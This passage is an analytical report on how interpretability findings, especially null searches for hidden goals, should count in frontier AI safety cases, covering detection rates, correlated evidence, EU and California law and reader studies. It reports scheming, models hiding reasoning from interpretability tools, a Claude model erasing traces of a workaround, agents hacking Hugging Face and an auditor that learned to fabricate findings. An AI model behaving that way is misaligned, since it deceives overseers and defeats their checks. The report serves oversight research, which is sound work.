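A positive finding can be useful even if the search often raises false alarms. Suppose a search detects 90% of hidden goals but also flags 10% of models that have none. Among the 10,000 models, it would flag 450 with a hidden goal and 950 without one, so only about a third of its alarms would be correct. But the developer can check each alarm by reading the transcript, changing the prompt, steering the model or looking for a cause in the training data, as Anthropic did when Claude Opus 4.6 replied in Russian. If these checks confirm the goal, the developer no longer depends on the search's accuracy, and the result can overturn the whole safety case.

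The developer has nothing to follow up after a null finding, so without other evidence its value is limited by the detection rate of the tool and reader together. False alarms reduce this value further because they make null findings less common among sound models. If a search detects 15% of hidden goals and wrongly flags 10% of sound models, a null finding lowers the chance of a hidden goal from 5% to only 4.7%. If the search flagged both kinds of model equally often, the chance would stay at 5%.

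Some positive findings are also hard to check, such as a sign that the model internally recognised a test but behaved no differently as a result. These findings are better treated as reasons to investigate than as established facts.

### When two findings count as one

Adding a second search for hidden goals helps less when it tends to miss the same goals as the first. Suppose two searches each detect 60% of hidden goals and both find nothing. If they miss goals independently, together they miss 16% of them, and the chance of a hidden goal falls from 5% to 0.8%. If they always miss the same goals, they miss 40%, and the chance falls only to 2.1%, the same as with one search.

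Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) express this with a formula, where E₁ and E₂ are the two null findings:

P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

The left side is the factor by which the second finding raises confidence in the claim. It is large when E₂ would be unlikely given E₁ alone but likely if the claim were also true. If the searches always miss the same goals, another null finding is certain after the first, and confidence does not change. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore advise developers who already have successful tests to look for a different kind of evidence instead of running more tests.

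Two searches by the same team are unlikely to be independent. Its members share expectations about what a hidden goal looks like. If they dismiss a phrase in an NLA explanation as harmless, they will probably dismiss an SAE feature with a similar label. They may also have chosen the same transcripts for both tools. If the goal was never active in those transcripts, neither tool could have revealed it, and a behavioural test on them would also have missed it.

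Shared training data causes a similar problem. Two tools trained on the same chat transcripts may both fail to represent a concept that is rare in those transcripts, and two AI readers based on the same model may misread an explanation in the same way. *Safety Cases* raises the concern that AI systems that monitor other models may make similar mistakes if they are trained on similar data. It suggests training them on different data and testing whether their mistakes become less correlated. An interpretability team could run a similar test by using both tools on models with planted goals and counting how often both miss the goal.

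Without such a test, the combined confidence could vary widely. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) describe two pieces of evidence that each provide 49% confidence in a claim. Together they provide 74% if they are independent, 49% if they overlap completely and 98% if they cover entirely different concerns. When developers cannot justify independence, the cautious choice is to count only the stronger piece. A second search still has some value because it may turn up a positive finding.

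### Criticisms of frontier safety cases

Even a well-tested finding can add little support to a poorly constructed safety case. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that AI researchers have borrowed the name and prestige of safety cases without enough of the methods behind them. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers develop a safety case from the start of a project until the system goes out of service. They identify hazards, change the design to reduce them and record the remaining risks. Work on frontier AI has mostly asked whether a finished model is safe to deploy. Feakins and colleagues object that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions throughout its development, not just because test planes did not crash.

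According to Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), if a system has run for n hours without failing and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is only about 50%. If engineers have good reason to be 95% confident that it has no critical faults, the same n hours support a prediction of about 10n further hours without a critical failure. Aircraft engineers get that prior confidence from detailed knowledge of the design. AI developers do not design a model's internal processes, so their prior confidence, like the 5% in the running example, has much weaker support.

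Feakins and colleagues also criticise cases that attach evidence to a claim without an argument connecting them. A developer that cited the null finding without defending the search would make this mistake. They warn that a safety case can become "paper safety", a document people use to approve a decision they have already made. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) respond to a related danger by proposing to assess whether decision-makers understand the case.

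Feakins and colleagues sketch an alternative safety case that covers two hazards: deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They arrange the evidence by stage, from development to monitoring after release. This would give interpretability work during training a clear place in the argument, but the developer would still need to show how often each search finds a real problem.

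Part of the criticism applies to an early stage of the work. AISI said in 2024 that it meant its first sketches to reveal open problems and did not expect them to provide high confidence. Feakins and colleagues accept that existing research has been valuable for thinking about the risks of deployment, and they think many quantitative methods from older industries may not work well for frontier AI. These are good reasons to keep publishing sketches, but they don't justify basing a release on one.

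Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) tested a complete safety case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Google DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind reasoned that such harm would require the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of the model's own situation, and behavioural tests suggested that the model lacked these abilities. Six reviewers spent about four person-months on the case.

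The reviewers found that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini did not show these abilities during testing, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked them in real use. Nine of the 11 situational awareness tests checked, in much the same way, whether the model would realise that it had to change a configuration file to complete its task, so the reviewers counted the 11 as about three distinct tests. They added that a model might have noticed the relevant fact and chosen not to act on it, and that Google DeepMind had not used interpretability to look for this.

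An interpretability search could help answer that objection. It could also add more than a twelfth behavioural test would, because it is a different kind of evidence. But if nobody had tested the readers, the search would have an undercutting defeater of its own.

The reviewers judged the case by the standard for a release decision, though they could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used it for one or had published it only as research. They had little contact with the company. They praised its unusually explicit argument and said the gaps reflected the state of the whole field. The review is therefore better evidence about how much such a case can support than about Google DeepMind's diligence. The reviewers also tried weighing the evidence with measures like Good's. They found the exercise valuable because it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but the outputs were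 not directly useful.

### Can interpretability reliably find a deceptive model?

In a personal essay, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Neel Nanda (2025), who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, argues that current research will not produce highly reliable ways to evaluate or monitor superintelligent systems, whether researchers look inside them or study their behaviour. He once shared some researchers' hope that better tools will eventually make a null finding strong enough to be the main support for a safety case, but he now rejects it.

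Nanda thinks people apply a double standard when they argue that researchers must look inside a model because a deceptive one could pass behavioural tests. Looking inside has equally serious problems. Interpretability tools miss things, and researchers seldom have a true answer to check the results against. Models also seem to contain many messy, half-learned rules that are hard to explain, and a capable model might learn to hide its reasoning from the tools. Proving that a model contains no mechanism for deception is especially hard, because nobody knows whether understanding 99% of the model would be enough. Nanda is more optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment, but says that failing to find misalignment is only weak evidence that it is absent. In the introduction to an interview with Nanda, Wiblin reports that Nanda now considers the field's most ambitious vision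 probably dead.

The position paper *Interpretability as Alignment* (2025) takes a more hopeful view. It argues that behavioural methods have trouble producing evidence that outsiders can verify, and that interpretability can fill the gap with causal evidence about how a model reaches its decisions. Nanda could accept much of this, since he supports further work on interpretability as one of several layers of defence. The disagreement is over how reliable to expect interpretability to be. Causal evidence can show that a mechanism researchers found does what they think, but it cannot by itself show that they found every mechanism that matters.

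In the comments on Nanda's essay, one reader proposed that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out any deceptive mechanism in the rest. Nanda answered that an explanation that seems complete can still carry unwanted information, for example in the exact strength of an SAE's features, and that many individually sensible rules might combine in unexpected ways. His main concern was whether researchers could ever understand that much of a model. Another commenter agreed with the idea in principle but said that no explanation so far had accounted for more than 20% to 50% of even the small parts of a model that researchers had tried to explain.

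The other reply set a lower bar. It argued that a model close to being aligned will tend either to deceive its developers or to help them align its successors, so researchers would need to know only whether the level of deception was high and rising or low and falling. This would be much easier than finding every mechanism, and tools that miss many individual cases could still measure a trend if their detection rate stayed the same. But if models became better at concealment, that rate could fall from one model to the next, and the measured level of deception would then fall even if the real level was rising.

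Under Nanda's argument, an imperfect search for hidden goals can still be one of several supports for a safety case. If other evidence has reduced the chance of a hidden goal to 1%, an independent search that detects half of such goals would reduce it to about 0.5% if it found nothing. A developer can claim that reduction only if it has measured the detection rate with the people who will read the results and has reason to think the search catches goals the other methods miss.

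## What do laws and regulators require of claims based on interpretability?

The AI laws of the European Union and California affect interpretability findings indirectly, through duties to make AI systems understandable, justify risk assessments and avoid misleading statements. They do not set a detection rate that a search for hidden goals must reach. Each of these duties creates a different difficulty for a developer that has never tested a finding on the people who read it.

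### A duty to let people interpret the system

The EU AI Act has detailed rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education and law enforcement. Suppose an employer uses an AI system to rank job applicants. The vendor adds a panel that lists the internal features most active for each applicant, with labels such as "relevant experience", and a recruiter oversees the rankings.

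The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the system to be transparent enough for the employer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The vendor's instructions must state the system's accuracy and the metrics the vendor used to test it. Where applicable, they must also describe how the system can help explain its output, but the article requires no metric for how well those explanations work. The vendor would therefore have to report the accuracy of the rankings, but could describe the feature panel without reporting how often recruiters misread it.

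The European Commission's *Article 14* goes further by addressing what the recruiter can do. People must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. The vendor must provide it in a way that enables them, "as appropriate and proportionate", to "correctly interpret" its output and to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) counts correct interpretation among the article's key requirements.

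A vendor with an untested panel might comply with Article 14, but it would have little evidence of this if a regulator asked. The vendor could point out that the article doesn't mention user studies and tells vendors to take account of the interpretation tools available. If no better tool exists, the vendor has arguably done what is proportionate. But whether the panel enables recruiters to interpret rankings correctly is a question of fact, and the vendor can't answer it by showing that the panel exists. In Kaur and colleagues' 2024 experiment, machine learning practitioners with interpretability tools were less accurate than those without them.

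The Act is much more precise about the human check it requires when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face. The user generally may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, though there are exceptions, including for some police and border work. Even this rule sets no error rate, and two people with the same training might make the same mistake.

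People the system harms also have a right to an explanation. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a rejected applicant could ask the employer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The employer would not have to explain the model's activations. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Researchers could test that by giving applicants explanations of decisions that contain known errors and counting how many of the errors the applicants find. Asking applicants whether an explanation was clear would be a poor substitute, because Xuan and colleagues' participants drew the most unsupported conclusions from the explanations they understood best.

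Most of these duties do not apply yet because an amending law of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), Articles 13 and 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Systems on the market before these dates will mostly be exempt unless their makers significantly change the design. Lawmakers said one reason for the delay was that technical standards were late. Those standards, or the guidelines that the Commission must write on these articles, could still specify how to test whether people interpret output correctly.

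The right to an explanation in Article 86 appears to be in force. The Omnibus did not postpone it, and the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk were postponed, so its practical effect before December 2027 is unclear.

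The Omnibus also weakened a duty that concerns readers more directly. The Act used to require companies to take measures to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it sufficiently. Companies now only have to support staff in developing that understanding, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

These provisions apply to a system's output and the decisions people base on it, so none of them directly covers the claim "found no sign of hidden goals", which is about a model's aims.

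### Can a clinician check the recommendation?

American medical law comes closer to judging software by how people use it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software that gives clinicians recommendations from the definition of a medical device, which exempts it from the Food and Drug Administration's device rules. One condition is that the software be intended to let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. Software that analyses medical images cannot qualify. In its guidance on the exemption, the agency looks at the information clinicians get from the software and its labelling, including the patient data used and the logic behind the recommendation.

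For example, a program might recommend an antibiotic and show the patient's test results and the treatment guideline it followed. A doctor can read both and reach a different conclusion. If the program instead showed a feature labelled "kidney risk", the doctor could examine the patient's kidneys but could not tell whether the label was right or whether the feature had affected the recommendation. A release committee likewise cannot independently review an explanation if it receives a paragraph of NLA output without the transcripts or the results of any other check.

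The condition still depends on what the software is intended to let clinicians do, and a maker could meet it without measuring how many wrong recommendations clinicians catch. A maker that qualifies also avoids the agency's usability testing, which applies to devices.

### A duty to justify a risk assessment

The rules for developers of the most capable models are closer to the running example. The main EU document is a code of practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on systemic risks, which are large-scale harms from the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed this part would apply to 5 to 15 companies. The code is voluntary, but the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains that signatories can show that they comply with the AI Act by following it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have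 signed.

Signatories must justify their criteria for accepting a risk, complete a full assessment before they put a model on the market, and report to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models. Under the chapter's opening principles, they will often need methods that are at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. If a method's detection rate is unknown, its failure to find a hidden goal cannot conclusively rule one out. The principles also call for precaution where scientific data are too scarce or too poor for a complete assessment. The data on people who read interpretability output fit that description.

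However, a state-of-the-art standard compares a developer with the rest of its field. If few interpretability teams test their readers, a developer that does not may still meet the standard. For much the same reason, PCAST refused to let forensic examiners define validity by their own consensus.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), relies more on disclosure. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, the risk that one incident involving a model kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. With each new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments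 and the results.

OpenAI answers both sets of rules in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published in May. The three documents treat evidence as follows.

| Subject | EU code | California's Act | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence from inside the model | Outside evaluators' access can include activations and gradients | No specific rule | Interpretability does not appear |
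| Quality of evaluations | State-of-the-art methods that limit deception by the model and bring out its full abilities | Developers describe how they apply standards and best practices | OpenAI combines test results with a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence |
| Outside evaluators | Required, with two exceptions | Developers describe how they use them and how far they took part | OpenAI "may" consult them |

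The code's entries on evaluation quality and outside evaluators come from two Future of Life Institute summaries, *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) and *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). A signatory does not need outside evaluators if it has already shown that the model is comparably safe, or if it cannot find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. The duty to limit deception gives developers a reason to use interpretability, for example to suppress test awareness by steering, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.6.

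The code gives evaluators with academic or professional qualifications a way to access the model's activations. Tlaie and Farrell recommend that national authorities certify or accredit outside evaluators. Such a scheme would be a natural place to require a test on models with known problems.

The AI Office's staff also have to interpret what developers send them. When the code was published, the experts who led the drafting urged the Commission to expand the office's AI safety unit to 100 people and to change how it recruits technical specialists. If the staff cannot question how a search was done, reporting a null finding to the regulator adds little scrutiny.

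OpenAI's framework contains two ideas that would suit interpretability evidence. First, OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as dangerously capable when it could not rule that out. A developer could likewise treat the risk of hidden goals as open after an inconclusive search. Second, OpenAI records the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate its justification for accepting a risk. If a release depended on a search that found no hidden goals, one such condition could be a later study showing that readers miss most signs of them.

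The framework is less specific about what happens if behavioural tests stop working. At its highest level for loss of control, which OpenAI calls exploratory, monitoring a model and its written reasoning "cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control". Developers would most want evidence from inside the model at that point, but the framework does not explain what evidence could replace monitoring.

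Under California's Act, a large developer can face a penalty for failing to follow its own framework. A promise in that framework to test the people who read the output of interpretability tools would be enforceable. OpenAI's statement that it "may" consult outside experts commits it to little. The Act thus gives developers a reason to promise less, although OpenAI has separate commitments as a signatory of the EU code.

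Interpretability could also affect what a developer has to report. Developers must tell California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering that a model has used deceptive techniques to get around their controls or monitoring. This applies only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. It can be hard to tell deception from tidying up, as when an early version of Claude Mythos Preview removed the traces of a workaround. That episode may have fallen well short of the Act's definition, but in a more serious case, a developer that misread an explanation could report deception that never happened or miss a reportable incident.

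### A ban on misleading claims

California's Act also forbids frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. The catastrophes it covers include a model escaping its developer's control, so the ban could apply to claims about hidden goals. A developer's statement that it "found no sign of hidden goals" might be true and still mislead people who take it to mean that the search would probably have found such goals if the model had them.

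The ban does not apply to a statement the developer made in good faith if it was reasonable under the circumstances. Legislators added this exception by amendment, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and also reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million. Under the final Act, large developers face up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can bring a case.

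Two developers might publish the same sentence about hidden goals. The first tested its search on 15 models with planted goals, found the goals in two and did not disclose this, so it would have trouble showing good faith. The second never tested its search on a known case and sincerely believes that it works. Its good faith is easier to defend, but it would also have to show that relying on an untested search was reasonable. If good faith were enough, developers would have an incentive not to measure their detection rates, because a poor result would make their public claims riskier.

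A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objects that the ban encourages companies to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. Large developers can't stay completely silent, because they must publish summaries of their assessments. But the Act does not require a card as detailed as the one for Claude Mythos Preview, and a cautious lawyer might well advise leaving out the uncertain findings about the model's internals, which would make the remaining claims harder to check. The exception for reasonable statements should reduce this risk if courts treat a finding published with its limits as reasonable.

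General consumer protection law applies to a wider range of claims. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company whose claims are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, even if the company did not intend to deceive. Advertisers need a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. If an advertisement cites a particular kind of evidence, such as laboratory tests, the company must have at least that evidence. A company advertising that interpretability research had shown its model to be free of hidden goals would need research capable of showing this. It is less clear how far these rules apply to a technical report that few consumers read.

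States have similar laws, which their attorneys general can enforce. In September 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to OpenAI about child safety. The letter was about harm to users, not findings about a model's internals, and sending a letter does not test a safety claim in court.

Under the EU's Digital Omnibus, companies whose AI systems the AI Office supervises can also be fined for giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request. If the office asked such a company how it had looked for hidden goals in a model, an answer that left out that it had examined only one layer could be incomplete.

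### Rewriting the claim

The developer can avoid most of these problems by claiming only what its search showed. If its team used an NLA and an AI grader, each part of the claim "interpretability found no sign of hidden goals" leaves out something the team knows.

| Original words | What they leave out | What the team can state |
|---|---|---|
| "Interpretability" | The tool and where the team applied it | An NLA at one layer, on fifty random tokens per transcript |
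| "found" | Who read the output | An AI grader, with two researchers checking a sample |
| "no sign" | What would have counted as a sign | No explanation that the grader marked as describing a concealed aim |
| "of hidden goals" | The situations in which a goal could have appeared | 2,000 simulated coding and office tasks |

A full statement for the safety case could read:

> We ran a natural language autoencoder on one layer of the model, at fifty random tokens from each of 2,000 transcripts of simulated coding and office tasks. An AI grader marked none of the resulting explanations as describing a hidden goal, and two researchers who checked 200 of them agreed. We have not measured how often this procedure detects a hidden goal in a model that has one, so the result does not show that this model has none.

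Many people will read only the summary, so it has to state the main limitation in the same sentence as the finding: "A limited interpretability search, whose detection rate we have not measured, flagged no concealed aims in 2,000 simulated tasks."

If the developer later tests the whole procedure, with the same grader and researchers, on 15 models with planted goals and finds 12 of the goals, it can replace the middle clause with "which found 12 of 15 planted goals in a test". It should then add to the statement that, because the test was small, the true miss rate on such models could be as high as 44%, and that a goal nobody planted may be harder to find.

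## What standard should a finding meet for each kind of decision?

A developer that describes a finding honestly must still decide how much should depend on it. If nobody has tested the finding on the people who read it, the developer could give it no weight, accept tests of the tool alone, or require more proof as more depends on the finding. Published work supports parts of each approach, but nobody appears to have defended any of them in full for interpretability evidence in release decisions.

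### No weight without a human study

Earlier experiments give good reasons to be strict. People rated spurious explanations almost as highly as good ones, and machine learning practitioners did worse with interpretability tools than without them. A developer that gives an untested finding some weight has no way to work out how much it should get. A flat rule against counting such findings also avoids arguments about their weight in the week before a release.

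Pičulin and colleagues come closest to defending this view. They argue that the purpose of explainable AI is to meet society's needs, so user studies are key to learning what a method is worth, and they want researchers to rely less on tests that don't involve people. But they do not claim that a finding is worthless without a user study, so the strict rule goes further than their argument.

A rule that interpretability findings must be validated on humans fails when somebody can check the finding another way. For example, once Anthropic had found the faulty data behind Claude Opus 4.6's Russian replies, a reader study would have added nothing. The rule could also reward bad studies, since a developer could technically satisfy it by asking 20 people whether an explanation seemed clear.

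### Are tests of faithfulness enough?

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) makes the best argument for leaving people out of evaluations of faithfulness. People's judgments of an explanation measure its plausibility, and a false explanation can be very plausible. The paper also rejects users' task performance as a measure of faithfulness, because that performance may reflect only a correlation between plausible explanations and good model outputs.

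They are right about how to measure faithfulness, but they do not claim that a faithful explanation is sufficient for a safety decision. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers some indirect support for that stronger claim. It treats interpretability as strong support for causal arguments, and none of the criteria it names for evidence, such as independence, coverage and reproducibility, concerns whether readers draw the right conclusion.

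This position may be acceptable for the results of steering experiments, which are harder to misread than a paragraph about an activation. It has problems with other kinds of evidence. Faithfulness metrics can disagree, as *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) points out, so a developer could choose the one that gives the most favorable result. Faithful explanations can also mislead people, as they did the participants in Xuan and colleagues' study. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) warns that a good score on a proxy does not establish that an explanation helps with the real task.

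Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety, propose evaluating every method on five dimensions:

- attribution faithfulness: whether the importance scores a method gives to parts of a model match their causal effects
- completeness: how much of the behaviour those parts account for
- stability: whether the result survives changes that should not matter, such as a paraphrased prompt
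- causal validity: whether the parts are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour
- human interpretability: whether people can understand and use the explanation

The framework treats no single dimension as sufficient. One measure for the last dimension is improvement in predicting what the model will do. The paper acknowledges that human studies are slow and expensive, and that any pass mark may be somewhat arbitrary. The framework therefore lists what to measure but does not set how good the results must be for a given decision.

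### A standard that rises with the finding's role

On the third view, the evidence a finding needs depends on what would happen if it were wrong and whether anybody would notice. Aviation engineers already qualify their tools in roughly this way. British financial auditors have a looser version, in which the checks on an AI tool depend on the tool and its intended use, according to ICAS's *FRC issues new guidance to support audit firms using emerging AI technologies*. For AI regulation, *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes that an assessor justify the required evidence based on the claim, how severe an error could be and whether anyone could reverse it. Where feasible, the assessor should set the standard before testing.

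In *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, Sanchez and Yu (2026) defend a graded standard of a different kind. Their five tiers begin with whether a method suits its task and end with predictions that new experiments confirm. In their main example, biologists reviewed gene interactions that a machine learning method had linked to a heart disease. They did not know which ones the method had ranked highly and which were controls. Laboratory experiments later confirmed four of the five genes and interactions the method suggested. Yu helped develop the method, so its high rating is not independent evidence for the tiers, but the blinded review is worth copying.

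Sanchez and Yu grade a method as a whole, whereas a role-based standard applies to each use of its output, because the same SAE search could be good enough to start an investigation but far too weak to end one. Applying a role-based standard to interpretability findings, with a separate requirement for human usability in each role, goes a step beyond the published proposals.

People may come to rely on a finding for more than it was first meant to support. For example, a researcher notes that a quick search showed nothing unusual, and two months later somebody cites the note in a safety case. Developers also have an incentive to describe a finding by its least demanding role. An outside reviewer can test the description by removing the finding from the case. If the conclusion no longer holds, the finding was a main support, even if the developer described it as something less.

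### Five roles

| Role of the finding | Proof of human usability needed | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Lead that starts an investigation | None in advance | Somebody checks the lead by other means before acting on it |
| Corroboration of other evidence | A blinded reading with control explanations mixed in | Readers who know the other evidence tend to see it confirmed |
| Null finding used as reassurance | A full reader study that measures how often readers clear a flawed model | Nobody follows up a null finding, so a miss stays hidden |
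| Automatic detector with measured error rates | A test of the people who respond to its alarms | A fixed threshold does the reading until an alarm reaches a person |
| Explanation given to a regulator or the public | A comprehension test on that audience | The audience can rarely check the finding and may act on a misreading |

A lead needs the least proof, but bad leads still waste time. On AuditBench, for example, false confessions distracted the AI auditor. A team should record how many of its leads turn out to be right. If only one in fifty does, the team could probably spend its time better.

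For corroboration, the blinded reading can be small. Suppose a transcript shows a model deleting a file, and the team wants to know whether the model was hiding something. The team mixes the NLA explanation of that step with nine explanations of steps where models deleted files for innocent reasons. It then asks readers who have seen none of the transcripts to pick the explanation that indicates concealment, which each has a one in ten chance of guessing. If several readers pick the right one, the explanation carries some information that they can recognize without seeing the transcript. The sentence they responded to could still be false, so the team also needs a faithfulness check.

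The null finding in the running example needs a full reader study, which a developer may not have time to run before a release. The developer can still publish the search and its limits, but the safety case's conclusion then has to rest on other evidence.

A detector's usefulness can still depend on the people who respond to its alarms. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring system that starts with activation probes and ends with a human response. In an invented example, such a probe runs on a million sessions, ten of them harmful. It catches nine of the ten and flags one harmless session in a thousand, so fewer than 1% of its roughly 1,000 alarms are real. If the people who respond get used to false alarms and dismiss a third of the real ones, the system catches six of the ten harmful sessions. A developer that measured only the probe would report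 a detection rate of 90% instead of 60%.

Error rates may also change with the setting. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) describes a detector trained to find false statements that two models both accept. It scored 0.82 on familiar kinds of data but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new datasets, where 0.5 is the score for guessing. Safety cases and audits should give a measured error rate full weight only for cases that resemble those in the test.

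An explanation for a regulator or the public has to be faithful, and its audience has to understand it. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) cites evidence that a technically correct explanation can still lead to inappropriate reliance if it doesn't suit its reader. A developer could test understanding by giving members of the public the one-sentence summary of its search and asking whether the search would have found a hidden goal if there were one. If the developer has never measured the detection rate, the right answer is that nobody knows, and the developer should rewrite the summary if most people answer yes.

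### Must the reader be human?

AI agents now do much of the reading in audits. After OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, METR had to investigate about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR delegated much of the analysis to AI agents and spent roughly $400,000 on them. No team of people could have read that much text in the time available, but METR described its AI readers as often unreliable.

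Another advantage of an AI reader is that a developer can test the same system that will conduct the audit. A study of human auditors measures a sample of people, some of whom may have changed jobs by the next release. But the AI reader's test results apply only to the version and instructions that were tested.

Such tests also need to include models without a problem. Rosu and Wang trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate models with hidden behaviours (*Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). With their first scoring methods, it learned to manufacture alarming findings or present conclusions it had not established. They got better results when a judge compared two investigations of the same model, but they had to include models with no planted behaviour to keep false alarms low. The resulting auditor matched the larger Claude Opus 4.6 on their overall measure.

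The main technical objection is that an AI reader may share the audited model's mistakes. Practitioners in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) raised this concern about using one model to audit another. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose grading an auditor's independence on who controls it, which technical components it shares with the audited system, and who could have altered the evidence, with the lowest of the three grades as the overall grade. If a developer had one Claude model read an NLA's account of another, the arrangement would get a low grade for shared components, particularly since the NLA consists of modified copies of the model under study.

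Adding more readers does not help much if they make the same mistakes. If each pair of n readers has a correlation of ρ between its errors, Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that they are worth

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent readers. Nine readers with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.8.

Choosing readers from different developers may help less than people expect. Gorbett and colleagues used probes on 15 open models to judge whether statements were true. Errors had an average correlation of 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. But with one type of probe, the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another it rose slightly. If two readers have miss rates p₁ and p₂, the chance that both miss a problem is

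p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

When each reader misses 20% of problems, lowering the correlation between their misses from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share that both miss from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and halving each miss rate reduces that share to 4.2%. These correlations come from judging fixed statements, which is much simpler than auditing a model, so they may not apply to audits. Still, a developer choosing a second AI reader should probably care more about its accuracy than about who made it.

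A human reader shares no components with an AI system, although both may miss the same difficult cases. Barez and colleagues suggest that experts check a random sample of an automated system's explanations, for example 5%, without knowing which ones other checks have flagged. This works well for finding common errors but poorly for rare ones. If an AI reader wrongly dismissed 20 explanations out of 10,000, a 5% sample would have about a 36% chance of missing all 20.

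Someone also has to take responsibility for signing off an AI model's release, just as the FRC leaves the audit firm and the partner in charge fully responsible for an audit's quality when AI agents do part of the work. An AI system can read the model's activations for that person if the developer has measured how often it is right on known cases. But the person has to understand what the AI system reported and how often such reports are wrong.

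### Testing the person who decides

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues propose that the decision-maker write a Personal Understanding Statement so that others can inspect that understanding. The statement is built like a small safety case, and its top claim is that the decision-maker understands enough to make the decision. The decision-maker has to demonstrate five capabilities for each of four subjects: the safety argument, the system and its setting, the decision itself, and why this was the right decision to consider.

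| Capability | What the decision-maker must be able to do | With the null finding |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Trace how the main claims follow from the evidence | Say why the search counts only if it would have shown a hidden goal |
| Explain | Put the argument into their own words | Tell a critic which transcripts and layer the team examined |
| Predict | Say how the case would change if conditions changed | Say what happens to the risk if the detection rate is 40% and not 80% |
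| Challenge | Think of plausible reasons for doubt | Ask whether the goal might appear only at another layer |
| Revise | Say what would make the case good enough | Name a further test or a narrower release |

Decision-makers may rely on someone else's understanding, but they have to state why they trust it. An executive who cannot interpret an NLA explanation could cite the team's measured detection rate, which is a better reason than the team's reputation. Decision-makers also have to state what they don't understand and whether the decision depends on it. The executive probably doesn't need to know how engineers trained the NLA, but does need to know how often readers of its explanations miss a goal.

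The proposed tests include defending the case without an AI assistant and responding to a plausible but flawed argument that an AI assistant produced. Barrett and colleagues applied the method to a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent. Members of the small team played the expert and the decision-maker for 12 weeks. Although they had worked on the safety argument themselves, they had to admit gaps in their understanding when they wrote their statements.

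The researchers devised tests for all five capabilities but acknowledge that they did not try them out, so nobody knows whether people who pass make better decisions. One way to find out would be to give decision-makers several safety cases, some with a serious planted flaw, and see whether those who pass the tests reject more of the flawed ones.

### A reader study with 60 models

A study to support a null finding could work as follows.

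1. Researchers prepare 30 models with a planted problem and 30 without. They use several training methods to plant the problems, and give some of the sound models harmless odd habits.
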